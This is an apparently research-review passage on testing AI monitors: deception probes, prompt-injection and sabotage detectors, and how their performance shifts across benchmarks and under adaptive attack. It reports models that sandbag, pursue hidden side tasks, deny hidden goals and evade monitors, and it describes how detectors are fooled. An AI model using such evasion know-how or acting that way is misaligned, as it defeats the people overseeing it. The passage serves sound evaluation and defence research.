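The ranking of the first three detectors reversed when the share of tool calls that went to known tools fell to somewhere between 78% and 48%. A developer who picked the detector with the highest AUC on familiar tools would therefore have picked the worst of the three for an agent whose tools were mostly new.

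The reversal comes from how logistic regression scores a run. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. If a run uses only unknown tools, every tool count is zero, so the tool counts add the same constant to every such run's score and cannot help rank them. The ranking then depends only on the behaviour features. Because the weights on those features were fitted together with the tool counts, they rank runs less well than weights fitted on behaviour features alone.

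The constant also ruins the threshold. No training run had a count of zero for every tool, so the detector never learned how to score such a run. When the researchers held out a whole domain, the constant multiplied the estimated odds of an attack by five to seven. Tool counts had raised the odds that much in only 11% to 15% of training runs. Nearly all runs shifted towards the attack side of the threshold, so detections and false alarms both rose.

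The sequence detector has a similar flaw. It represents each tool by a list of numbers learned in training, with one extra list for "unknown tool". No training run contained an unknown tool, so the detector never learned useful numbers for that list. Replacing a random 20% of the tool names with "unknown" during training largely fixed the problem without hurting performance on familiar tools.

The reversal also appeared when Abbasi and colleagues held out whole domains. The combined detector ranked runs less well than the behaviour detector in all five domains, and the sequence detector was worse still, with AUCs of 0.639 to 0.736. Another detector avoided the problem by using a general-purpose language encoder to convert the full text of each step into numbers, so it handled a new tool name like any other text. Its AUC stayed between 0.904 and 0.959.

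But its threshold still failed in the five new domains. In three of them, the false alarm rate rose to between 5% and 11%, from 0.1% on familiar domains. In the other two, the detection rate fell from 80% to 35% and 62%. So training on hidden tool names can repair a monitor's ranking, but its threshold can still drift for other reasons.

A domain where every tool is new is an extreme case. In a similar test on recorded runs from a second benchmark, AgentDojo, the behaviour detector did not consistently outperform the combined one.

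### Near chance on a second benchmark

Abbasi and colleagues next tested the detectors trained on AgentDrift on 2,294 AgentDojo runs with a successful attack and 392 without any attack. As a control, they retrained each type of detector on AgentDojo and tested it on user tasks that were not in its training data.

| Detector | Within AgentDrift | AgentDrift to AgentDojo | Within AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
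| Behaviour features only | 0.830 | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Behaviour features and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Tool sequence | 0.936 | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Text of each step, encoded | 0.998 | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Word frequencies | 0.999 | 0.520 | 0.996 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 0.930 (no training) | – |

Every trained detector was indistinguishable from guessing on the new benchmark. The control matters because a low score can also mean that the features are useless for the new task. That is partly true of the behaviour features, which reached only 0.741 even after training on AgentDojo. It can't explain the word-frequency detector's failure to transfer, because that detector was near perfect on each benchmark when trained on it.

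Both benchmarks contain surface cues that make this possible. AgentDrift's runs came from templates that differed by type of run, and the text "2026" appeared in 74% of the ordinary training runs but 5% of the hijacked ones. In AgentDojo, 99.6% of the successful attacks contained one of five fixed attack phrases, and no ordinary run did. A rule that searched for those phrases had an AUC of 0.998. Neither cue helps on the other benchmark.

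The behaviour detectors had learned a cue that reversed between datasets. Hijacked runs in AgentDrift tended to have shorter tool outputs, and average output length had the largest weight in the behaviour detector. In AgentDojo, hijacked runs had slightly longer outputs than ordinary ones.

The result also depends on which runs count as normal. Adding 4,987 failed attacks to the normal class raised the transferred AUCs to between 0.572 and 0.645, because the detectors scored failed attacks lower than ordinary runs. This improvement would not help a developer whose traffic is mostly free of attacks.

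AlignmentCheck, which prompts a language model to judge whether each action serves the user's request, did far better than any trained detector. Its AUC was 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. The language model is never shown the tool outputs, so it could not have recognised the attack phrases in them. Part of AlignmentCheck's success may still be specific to AgentDojo, because Meta, which released the prompt, had evaluated it on that benchmark and may have used the results to refine it.

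The monitor ranked runs well but raised too many false alarms to be usable. With Llama 3.3 70B and the decision rule as released, it flagged 90% of hijacked runs and 17.3% of ordinary ones. If 2% of runs were hijacked, 1,000 runs would produce about 188 alarms, of which 18 would be true, a precision of 0.096.

Replacing the model behind the prompt with Claude Sonnet 5.5 made the alarms more reliable on AgentDojo but less reliable on AgentDrift. On AgentDojo, the false alarm rate was 3.8%, which gives a precision of 0.320 (95% interval 0.203 to 0.591) at the same attack rate. On AgentDrift, this version flagged 31.3% of normal runs, and its precision was 0.054.

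AgentDrift includes some normal runs designed to be hard to tell from attacks, and precision depends heavily on their share. The detector that combines behaviour and tool counts had an AUC of 0.879 on the usual mixture of normal runs. At a 2% attack rate, its precision was 0.117 if all the normal runs were ordinary and 0.039 if all were hard. Precision on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to precision on another system, even at the same attack rate.

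These results cover one pair of benchmarks in one direction. The tools, the models that produced the runs, the style of attack and the definition of a successful attack all changed together, so nobody can tell from these results which change made the monitors perform worse.

### Below 0.5 on another kind of deception

Deception probes allow a narrower comparison, in which the model stays fixed and only the kind of deception changes. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) makes this comparison for four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters. One dataset contained true and deliberately false answers to factual questions, a second contained deception in role-play, and a third contained answers that contradict what the model appears to believe. For each model and dataset, Kumar trained a logistic regression on the activations at the last token of the answer.

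On new examples of the same kind, the probes' AUC was at least 0.998 for false facts and at least 0.982 for every kind. The table shows how they performed on the other kinds.

| Trained on | Tested on | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False facts | Role-play | 0.572 | 0.512 | 0.443 | 0.460 |
| False facts | Contradicted beliefs | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.753 | 0.147 |
| Role-play | False facts | 0.567 | 0.874 | 0.859 | 0.774 |
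| Role-play | Contradicted beliefs | 0.797 | 0.854 | 0.433 | 0.222 |
| Contradicted beliefs | False facts | 0.533 | 0.327 | 0.442 | 0.402 |
| Contradicted beliefs | Role-play | 0.503 | 0.488 | 0.520 | 0.502 |

An AUC of 0.147 means that when an honest answer is paired with a deceptive one, the probe scores the honest answer higher about 85% of the time. As with some of the lie detectors under a shared role prompt, the probe still responds to something that differs between honest and deceptive answers, but the difference is in the opposite direction from the one in its training data.

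For a monitor already in use, an AUC of 0.147 is worse than guessing. Under the equal-variance model, it corresponds to an effect size of −1.48. At a threshold that gave 5% false alarms, the monitor would then catch about 0.1% of the deceptive answers, compared with 5% for random alarms at the same rate.

Reversing the score would raise the AUC to 0.853, but a developer would need labelled examples of the new kind of deception to know that it needed reversing. The kind of deception alone isn't enough to predict the direction. On the same pair of datasets, the 12-billion-parameter model had an AUC of 0.753, so reversing its score would have made a fairly good probe do worse than chance. A reversed probe would also get false facts almost entirely wrong.

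Kumar asked whether the probes failed only because each kind of deception is easiest to read at a different layer. Retraining them at the layer that suited the new dataset did not help on average for the 12- and 27-billion-parameter models. But this analysis starts from average AUCs of 0.711 and 0.602, while the figures in the table average 0.575 and 0.418. Until someone explains the mismatch, the analysis is weak evidence against the layer explanation.

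In another check, Kumar found that between 29% and 41% of the answers labelled as false facts still contained the correct answer, because the model had failed to lie when told to. On both the 4- and 27-billion-parameter models, the probe separated these correct answers from honest ones as well as it separated real lies, with AUCs of 0.998 or more. It was apparently detecting the instruction to lie in the system prompt. There is no particular reason to expect such a probe to work on a dataset that elicits deception in another way.

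### A fix for changes of style

Kumar also kept the instruction to tell the truth or lie but changed the style of the answers, for example by telling the model in the system prompt to answer like a pirate or a five-year-old child. Across eight such styles, each tested on 200 honest and 200 deceptive answers, the mean AUC of the false-facts probe fell to 0.652 on the smallest model, 0.759 on the 4-billion-parameter model, 0.609 on the 12-billion-parameter model and 0.485 on the largest. No style gave more than 0.544 on the largest model, so a harmless request to write differently was enough to make the probe nearly useless there.

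Training on more varied data largely solved this. Kumar added answers in four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four. The mean AUC on the unseen styles was 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the 27-billion-parameter model. Sarcasm had the lowest AUCs, at 0.937 and 0.932.

The extra styles account for only about 0.06 of the improvement from 0.485 to 0.983. Kumar also chose a new layer for the 27-billion-parameter model in this experiment, and at that layer a probe trained without any styled data already had a mean AUC of 0.921 on the unseen styles. The change of layer may not explain the rest of the improvement, because the corresponding figure for the 4-billion-parameter model's probe, also trained without styled data, rose from 0.778 to 0.916 between the first experiment and the second.

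Training on added styles doesn't settle whether a probe can transfer between kinds of deception. All the styled answers came from the same factual questions and the same pair of instructions, so, as Kumar acknowledges, a probe could still succeed by recognising the instruction to lie. The added styles taught the probe to handle answers written in the style of a pirate or a poet, but finding out whether they taught it anything else would require a test on role-play or contradicted beliefs.

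Results on a smaller model also depended on how closely the new deception resembled the deception in the training data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* trained five deception probes on Llama 3.1 8B, using 306 true facts that the model processed under an honest and a deceptive system prompt. The probes' AUCs were 0.948 to 1.000 on held-out facts, but 0.571 to 0.722 on the new datasets combined.

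Within that range, four of the five probes had AUCs above 0.95 on the AI Liar dataset, which has only 54 examples, but none exceeded 0.706 on the Roleplaying dataset, which has 742. In AI Liar, as in the training data, the honest and deceptive cases contain identical answers and differ only in the system prompt, whereas in Roleplaying the scenario stays the same and the answer changes. The near-perfect scores on AI Liar may therefore reflect the shortcut in the training data, even though the dataset is new.

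The paper found that AUCs fell more uniformly for probes that detect high-stakes conversations, such as a request for help with a failing dam. These probes had AUCs of 0.885 to 0.996 on synthetic prompts. Their AUCs were 0.20 to 0.28 lower on longer conversations with real people, where the best probe reached 0.774.

### Sabotage probes trained on 153,000 examples

The strongest positive result comes from *Telling FIBS*, which tested whether a much larger and more varied training set would produce probes that work on agents. FIBS ("Falsehoods in Broad Settings") contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of data, and the researchers used 152,980 of them for training. In half of the transcripts, the assistant's last reply contradicts something already established in the conversation or generally known.

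The researchers designed the data to rule out several likely shortcuts. They balanced the classes and controlled for transcript length and the number of messages. Many transcripts end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and the "yes" or "no" reply can be truthful or false whether or not the first answer was truthful, so a probe can't succeed on these transcripts by checking whether they contain a lie somewhere.

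The test data came from two separate agent benchmarks, SHADE-Arena and BashArena. Each agent had a legitimate task, and in some runs its instructions also included a hidden side task that the user had not asked for. After each tool call, the researchers inserted a question about the agent's conduct and compared the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No". Every step from the start of the side task on counted as anomalous, while earlier steps and all steps in honest runs counted as normal.

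The best probes had AUCs of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena. The best language-model monitors, which read the agent's actions but not its private reasoning, reached 0.977 and 0.976. The gap was wider at a 1% false alarm rate, where one probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps in runs by Qwen3.5-397B than a monitor built on the large open model Kimi K3.

This is good evidence that a probe can transfer to a new environment, because the training data consisted mostly of conversations and the test involved long runs with tools. But several features of the test make it easier than catching sabotage in practice:

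- The researchers set each threshold on the test data, so the detection rates at 1% false alarms are optimistic for both probes and text monitors.
- They instructed the agents to pursue the side task. The probes read activations that presumably carry traces of that instruction, while the text monitors did not see the system prompt. Steps before the side task begins provide a partial control, since the agent already has the instruction and the steps count as normal.
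- The inserted question differed between benchmarks. On SHADE-Arena the researchers asked, "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" On BashArena they asked about a hidden side task, because less specific questions produced false alarms in long runs. A developer who doesn't know what form the misbehaviour will take can't always choose such a precise question.

The probes also did well on some lies that nobody could identify from the text. The researchers tested them on eight models that had been fine-tuned to have a hidden goal, which the models would deny when asked. The probes separated false denials from true ones with an AUC of at least 0.904 on five models, 0.83 and 0.81 on two more, and 0.63 on the last. The researchers argue that the last model may not have believed it had the goal, since the AUC rose to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the hidden behaviour.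 Across the eight models, though, the probe added little over a baseline that used only the model's own probability of admitting the lie, with a median AUC of 0.908 for the probe and 0.913 for the baseline.

### Monitoring another model

Most success across models comes from training a new monitor for each model, as Anthropic did with its sleeper agents. *Telling FIBS* likewise trained separate probes for nine models. A probe generally can't be applied to the activations of a model with a different internal structure. A text-based monitor can be used on a new model without retraining, but it may perform poorly. Dubey's monitor did little better than guessing on a second model until it was recalibrated.

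*MAADBENCH* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 detectors on runs from five language models. Teams of agents solved "escape rooms" assembled from small problems in mathematics, coding, planning and observation. Each problem had a known answer, so a program could label every wrong step without a human or language model as judge. The comparison used 17,180 steps, about 20% of them wrong.

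The best detector trained on fully labelled data had an AUC of 0.88. Gemma 4 models that judged the steps without examples scored 0.54 to 0.60. The language-model detectors were also the most sensitive to which model had produced the run. The AUC of the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, given a few examples, varied by almost 0.38 across the five models that produced the runs. The detectors trained on labelled data varied considerably less.

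That stability is weaker evidence than it appears, because Ma and colleagues seem to have pooled steps from all five models before splitting them into training and test data. The supervised detectors were therefore probably trained on mistakes by every model they were tested on, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would work on a new model.

A sixth model could well make different mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 made no planning errors but got 54% of its clue-reading steps wrong. GPT-5.4 got 34% of its planning steps wrong and fewer than 2% of its clue-reading steps. Planning errors were the hardest type to detect, with an average AUC of 0.51 across detectors. A team that replaced DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-5.4 would therefore face many more planning errors, which most of these detectors miss.

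The poor results for language-model detectors are consistent with AlignmentCheck's success on AgentDojo. A hijacked agent eventually does something its user did not ask for, such as sending money to a stranger, which a reader who knows the request can often spot. But a wrong step in an escape room may be a plausible answer to a legitimate question, and finding the error can require solving the problem again.

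### How strong an anomaly the test contains

A monitor can appear excellent or useless on the same kind of anomaly, depending on how strong the researchers make it. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (Hong, 2026) shows this with simulated robots, which are much simpler than language-model agents but allow precise control over the anomaly. The monitor predicts the robot's next sensor readings and measures its prediction error. After 300 normal steps, Hong added an error to the velocity readings and increased it by a fixed amount ε at every step, testing 16 values of ε between 0.0001 and 0.5.

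The detection rate rose from about 0% to about 100% over a narrow range of ε. For HalfCheetah, a running robot, the rise came somewhere between ε = 0.0003 and 0.004, depending on the monitor's settings. A study would have found almost perfect detection if it had tested only ε = 0.05, and almost none if it had tested only 0.0001.

Within each robot's environment, a formula based on the monitor's settings explained 78% to 97% of the variation in the position of this jump, but a single formula for all four environments explained only 45%. On Walker2d, the monitors raised alarms in 12% to 44% of episodes that had almost no added error, so false alarms account for part of any high detection rate there.

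The shape of the anomaly mattered as well as its strength. Hong replaced the growing error with one that rose and fell in a regular cycle, and no monitor detected it at any value of ε. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because with ε = 0.01 the growing error reaches 7 by the end of an episode, while the cyclical error never exceeds 0.01. But size alone doesn't explain the failure, because the monitors missed cyclical errors of up to 0.5 on HalfCheetah, where the most sensitive settings could detect a growing error that ended at about 0.2.

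Some anomalies caused failures before any monitor detected them. At ε = 0.05, Hopper, a one-legged robot, fell on average 25 steps after the drift began, before any monitor had raised an alarm. Hopper is unstable anyway and fell in about half of the episodes with almost no drift, but a stronger anomaly still does not guarantee that an alarm will come in time.

Anomalies in language model studies also vary in strength, though these studies rarely have a parameter like ε to control it. An explicit order to lie is probably a stronger intervention than mild pressure, which may be one reason Asad and colleagues found requested lies easier to detect than deception under pressure. A near-perfect AUC on blatant attacks or instructed sabotage doesn't show how well the monitor would detect subtler versions.

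### Variety, model size and the kind of shift

Differences between kinds of new data are clearest when researchers test the same monitor on each, because its size and training can't explain them. Kumar's false-facts probe for the 4-billion model had an AUC of 0.998 on the kind of data it was trained on, 0.759 on average in new styles and 0.215 on contradicted beliefs. Abbasi and colleagues' detectors still worked on new tasks, lost much of their ranking ability with new tools, and were no better than chance on a new benchmark. In both studies, detectors trained on the target data did far better on it, so detection there was possible.

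This pattern fits the idea that a monitor transfers when the cues it learned still accompany the behaviour. That would also explain why AI Liar was so much easier than Roleplaying. But the explanation is partly circular unless researchers identify the cue in advance, and they have usually identified it after seeing which transfers failed.

There is encouraging evidence that varied training data help, but the effect of variety is hard to separate from the effect of having more data. Kumar's added styles improved the AUC on unseen styles by about 0.06 with the model and layer fixed, but they also enlarged the training set. *Telling FIBS* varied the number of training examples from about 3,000 to the full 153,000, and performance on SHADE-Arena was still improving at the largest size. Every training set drew equally on all 28 families, so that experiment measured only the effect of quantity.

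*Telling FIBS* and *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* differ in model size, probe type, the use of an inserted question and the behaviour tested, so the gap between an AUC of 0.706 and one of 0.987 can't be attributed to any one of these differences. *Probing and Steering* used fewer than 500 training examples for its deception probes, which may suggest that variety is decisive, but this comparison can't establish that.

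Model size has no consistent effect. Results improved with size in *Telling FIBS*, but this may partly reflect the test runs, because each model produced its own and the larger models' sabotage may have been easier to recognise. Kumar found no steady improvement with size in transfer between kinds of deception, and the largest model did worst. Style changes also hurt the largest model most, perhaps because it followed the style instructions more faithfully. If so, the larger models faced a stronger shift, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

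*Probing and Steering* suggests model size as the reason its best probe reached only 0.706 on Roleplaying, while a similar probe on Llama 3.3 70B reached 0.964. It gives the same explanation for the high-stakes probes, where its AUC was 0.755, compared with about 0.96 for a similar probe on a 70-billion-parameter model. The paper did not test a larger model itself, but it quotes a comparison by McKenzie and colleagues, who developed the high-stakes probes. In that comparison, the same probe scored 0.887, 0.913 and 0.916 on models with 8, 27 and 70 billion parameters. The 0.03 difference between the smallest and largest models leaves most of the 0.2 gap in the high-stakes results unexplained.

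The comparison between AlignmentCheck and the trained detectors on AgentDojo is confounded too. AlignmentCheck was not trained on AgentDrift, so it could not have learned that benchmark's shortcuts. It also uses a far larger model, receives the user's request and checks directly whether the agent's action serves that request. Any of these differences could explain much of the gap between 0.930 and 0.520. A small detector that also receives the user's request would be a useful comparison.

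## What testing against an adaptive adversary adds

An adversary looks for the change in input that a monitor handles worst, whereas a new task or tool changes the input without regard to how the monitor works. The adversary may be an outsider who plants instructions in an agent's data, or the monitored model itself, if it pursues something its developers would stop. Abbasi and colleagues' audit showed that evaluations rarely include an adaptive adversary, so published AUCs usually don't measure how well a monitor performs against one.

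### Fixed cases, imitators and adversaries that adapt

Testing on a fixed set of hard cases measures the detection rate on those cases, and at best on others from the same source. In its July 2026 tests of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic used a fixed set of 1,130 attacks from a red-teaming contest, chosen because they worked on several models. A single attempt hijacked the agent 0.2% of the time. Anthropic warns that fixed datasets can give a false sense of security, because a model may resist familiar attacks and still fail against new ones.

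A scripted imitator follows a prewritten rule for looking normal in some respect. An example would be an agent programmed to match the average run length and mix of tool calls of ordinary agents. If the monitor still detects the imitator, the monitor doesn't depend on those statistics alone. But the script doesn't change in response to alarms, so the result doesn't extend to other ways of looking normal.

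An adaptive adversary uses what it knows about the monitor to search for cases that the monitor misses. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which studies image classifiers, calls an attack adaptive only if it is built after the defence is complete, and compares a final attack of this kind to evaluation on test data. If the developers then change the monitor, they need a new attack, just as they would need new test data. The detection rate measured under such an attack is an upper bound on the worst-case rate, because a better search might push it lower.

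Defences and detectors can perform far worse against adaptive attacks than on fixed tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original evaluations of most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most of them. The defences were not specifically anomaly monitors, but published adaptive tests have also brought some near-perfect detectors close to chance. In *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) report that the AUC of a text-based detector fell from 0.978 to 0.560. They also cite three other studies in which adversaries evaded monitors of activations.

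### One miss in a hundred attempts

Average performance is a poor guide to the worst case even without an adversary. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion times. A million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, so they can't distinguish this system from one that never fails. An adversary who searches for the failure might find it quickly.

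Repeated attempts cause a similar problem at much higher failure rates. If a monitor detects each attempt with probability D and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one miss in n attempts is

1 − Dⁿ.

If a monitor detects each attempt with 99% probability, an adversary who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of evading it at least once. Keeping that chance below 5% would require a detection rate of 99.95% per attempt.

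The calculation assumes that the adversary can keep trying after an alarm. If the first alarm permanently ends its access, the adversary has to get past the monitor on its first attempt, which has a 1% chance of succeeding. The developer's response to an alarm can therefore matter more than a further improvement in detection.

However, attempts are rarely independent. The table compares the formula for independent attempts with measured results for two Claude models. The Opus 4.5 figures come from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The Opus 5 figures are Anthropic's, with extended thinking on and additional safeguards off. Both sets of figures count hijacked agents rather than missed alarms, but the arithmetic is the same.

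| Test | Success per attempt | Attempts | At least one success, if independent | At least one success, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 33% (13 of 40 scenarios) |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% (1 of 14 scenarios) |

The measured rates are lower because successes cluster in particular scenarios. In the computer-use test, about 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in one scenario. The 0.54% is therefore an average of a success rate of about 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the other 13.

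If the miss rate q varies between scenarios, and attempts within a scenario are independent, the chance of at least one miss in a randomly chosen scenario is 1 − E[(1 − q)ⁿ], where n is the number of attempts and E is the average over scenarios. This chance is never higher than it would be if every scenario had the average miss rate. In the extreme case, a monitor that detects 99% of attempts on average misses every attempt in 1% of scenarios and none in the rest. A hundred attempts in one random scenario then have only a 1% chance of producing a miss.

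If a monitor detects 99% of attempts on average, an adversary who can spread 100 attempts over unrelated scenarios still has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Once it finds a scenario that the monitor misses, it can succeed there every time. An adversary that learns from its failures may also do better than the formula for independent attempts predicts. If exactly one attempt in every hundred gets through, average detection is still 99%, but at least one miss in 100 attempts is certain. The same average is therefore compatible with any chance of a miss from 1% to 100% over 100 attempts, and only a test with repeated attempts can show what that chance is for a given monitor.

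### What the report of a test must state

Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to specify the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities, because a claim of robustness can't be falsified without them. They recommend assuming that the adversary knows how the defence works. A defender may keep something secret, as a cryptographer keeps a key, but the secret should be easy to replace and impossible to work out by querying the system.

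An adaptive test may be too pessimistic about a particular deployment. Anthropic calls its assumptions deliberately permissive, since real attackers usually don't know the target system and they risk detection with each attempt. Readers can allow for this only if the report states what the adversary knew.

Results also depend on which monitor the adversary targeted. Soopal and colleagues studied models trained to deliberately fail mathematics problems when told that an audit was under way. The adversary adapted only to the text-based detector, and an activation probe still separated the adapted model from the original with an AUC of 1.000. The researchers don't count this as evidence that the probe is robust. Nobody had tried to evade it, and it also flagged about 99% of examples from harmless models with similar training.

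The adversary's search budget can change the result as much as the choice of monitor, so a robustness figure can be misleading without it. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the adversary had 150 queries and 66% at the largest budget.

A report should also say when the search stopped. Suppose a team stops at its first success and reports one success in however many attempts it made. If the true success rate is 1%, the reported rate will average 4.7%, because a lucky early success produces a very high rate. If the team stops too soon without a success, the monitor looks robust. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the length of the search and checking that it finds nothing more.

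That check can still mislead, because one search may stop improving when a different one would find more successful attacks. *Agent Swarms* tested an existing attack that broke 2 of 80 scenarios, and changing its number of turns didn't seem to help. The paper's own adaptive attack broke 6 of 80 within 25 queries. The counts are small, but a researcher who had used only the first attack might have concluded the search was complete.

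An attack evades a monitor only if the model still behaves harmfully, because a monitor that raises no alarm when the model behaves well is correct. Soopal and colleagues repeated their adapted attack in eight training runs, and the detector raised no alarm in any of them. In one run, though, the model had hardly learned to underperform (its accuracy dropped by 4 percentage points), so only seven runs count as evasions. Eight other models underperformed under the prompt used to check them but not under the prompt used to test the detectors, so a detector that raised no alarm on them would not have missed anything either. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand to make sure that none succeeded only by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

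Attacks can overfit, just as monitors can. Suppose an adversary tries 1,000 candidate attacks on the same 20 cases, and each candidate has a 5% chance of evading the monitor in each case. The best candidate will evade it in about 26% of those cases, or roughly five of them, but in only 5% of new cases. Success on held-out cases measures how well an attack generalises, though an attack doesn't need to generalise if the adversary can practise on the real target.

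It can be hard to tell whether a test overstates or understates an attacker's success, as Anthropic's coding test shows. The attacker had trained on the same 40 scenarios used in the test, so it would probably succeed less often on new ones. But it had trained against earlier models, and an attacker that had practised on Opus 5 could probably do better.

Results against an adaptive adversary are easy to misread without two further numbers. The first is the false alarm rate at the tested threshold, since a more robust monitor may also raise more false alarms. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise measures how useful the defended agent remains, and it sets out in advance what success or failure of the attacks would mean. The second is the detection rate when a case counts as detected only if the monitor catches every attack tried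 on it. If one attack evades the monitor in 10 of 100 cases and another evades it in 10 different ones, each has a success rate of 10%, but an adversary with both can evade it in 20%.

### What a found failure and a failed search show

When an adversary finds a run that a monitor misses, this proves that the monitor can fail but doesn't show how often it does, because the adversary was looking for failures. If an adversary finds 50 such runs, the monitor might miss half of all anomalous runs in ordinary use or one in a million. Estimating that rate requires a random sample of the runs in question, and no such sample exists for adversaries that nobody has met yet.

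Failing to find an attack that works is weaker evidence than finding one. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences that their own developers had tried and failed to break with adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, so running a standard set of attacks is not enough.

The number of failed attempts matters less than their variety. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, wrote that 6,000 failed attempts provide no guarantee against someone with a more sophisticated approach. If the attempts were independent, the same calculation as for false alarms gives a 95% upper limit of 0.05% on the success rate, but that limit applies only to further attempts of the same kind.

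A failed search for ways to evade a monitor is still some evidence that the monitor is robust. Researchers can strengthen this evidence by first showing that the same attack defeats a monitor known to be weak, which rules out a bug in the attack. Carlini and colleagues also point out that if a powerful adversary can't make a system fail, the system is unlikely to fail by chance.

There is one kind of adversary that testing before deployment can't rule out. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, considers one that behaves exactly like a harmless system until it has approval and acts only afterwards. Suppose a test approves harmless systems with probability at least 1 − γ, and approval permits H runs without further inspection. If the adversary causes harm in a share v of those runs, compared with p for a harmless system, the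 expected number of extra harmful runs is at least

H(v − p)(1 − γ).

With 1,000 runs, v = 50%, p = 1% and a 95% chance of approval, that is about 466. A stricter test lowers this number only if it also rejects more harmless systems. The test's statistical guarantee still holds, but it covers only behaviour during the test.

In one of Singh's experiments, continued monitoring after approval, with the power to withdraw that approval, cut violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 task opportunities, although the agent also carried out fewer tasks. This result is a reason both to keep a monitor running and to distrust a single test.

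### When testers tell a model to evade its monitors

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and stated that it is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering or acting) and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on certain sabotage tasks.

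OpenAI cautions that these findings come mostly from tests where it told the model to evade monitoring. They show what Astra can do when asked, not how often it would try unprompted. In OpenAI's other evaluations, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions, and OpenAI reports no evidence of reasoning hidden inside unrelated text. It still takes the trend seriously and wants auditing methods that don't depend on the chain of thought.

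Reduced monitorability also makes some encouraging results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. The number of flags alone doesn't show whether Astra misbehaved less, or misbehaved as often as Sol and was detected at half the rate.

### When the true label is in dispute

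Checking that the harmful behaviour survived is easy when the behaviour is a concrete event. If the agent's task is to copy a forbidden file to an outside server, for example, a program can check whether the file arrived. Some developers want classifiers for something less concrete, intentional misalignment, in which an agent knowingly breaks its developer's rules.

Some researchers who build such classifiers argue that adversarial testing works badly on them. Suppose a coding agent uses a database function that doesn't filter out malicious input, and writes in its notes that this is a good opportunity to escape. Most readers would call that intentional. Without the note, the same code could be a careless mistake. A search for transcripts that the classifier misses will tend to produce cases like the one without the note, where people disagree about whether there was anything to detect. The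 tester then can't tell whether the classifier failed or the label was wrong.

Intent is hard to see, and it belongs to the agent rather than the transcript. In an adversarial test, the "agent" is often a helpful model following a human tester's instructions, so it is unclear whose intent the label should describe.

Testers could partly solve this problem in three ways. They could accept only transcripts that every expert on a panel considers intentional, but this would leave out subtle cases. They could replace the label with a list of dangerous actions that a program can check, but the classifier would then no longer test for intent. They could also train a model to have a known tendency and label the model instead of each transcript. Soopal and colleagues did something close to this, since they could measure deliberate underperformance as a drop in accuracy over many questions.

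The same researchers still favour using these classifiers now. Classifiers can provide evidence of how current agents misbehave in real use, which artificial test scenarios may not represent well. Building them is also practice for building monitors that block dangerous actions, which need much of the same infrastructure and which testers can evaluate adversarially. The evidence will be biased towards cases the classifier can recognise, so a low count of flagged transcripts wouldn't show that intentional misalignment is rare.

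## How to design a test that would support generalisation

An adaptive attack is most informative against a finished monitor, so it comes last in a validation study. The earlier steps have a natural order too:

1. Write down the claim, including the behaviour, the agents, the environments and the two error rates.
2. Finish the monitor, threshold included, and freeze it.
3. Choose test environments that played no part in building it.
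4. Collect normal and anomalous runs in each of them.
5. Run surface baselines, such as step count, on the same runs.
6. Score every run once and apply a decision rule written before the test.
7. Hand the frozen monitor to an adaptive adversary.

Medical researchers face a similar problem, since a model that predicts deaths or complications well in one hospital may do badly in another. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) describes external validation as applying a model exactly as originally specified to relevant data from outside its development. If the model is refitted to the new data, the test evaluates a different model. Developers who plan to recalibrate a monitor at each new site should therefore settle on the recalibration procedure before the test, including the number of calibration runs, and then test that procedure.

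### Matching the environments to the claim

A testable claim might be that, at one fixed threshold, the monitor catches at least 80% of hijacked runs and flags at most 2% of normal ones, averaged over a company's office environments. The claim that "the monitor detects hijacked agents" is too vague for any test to refute.

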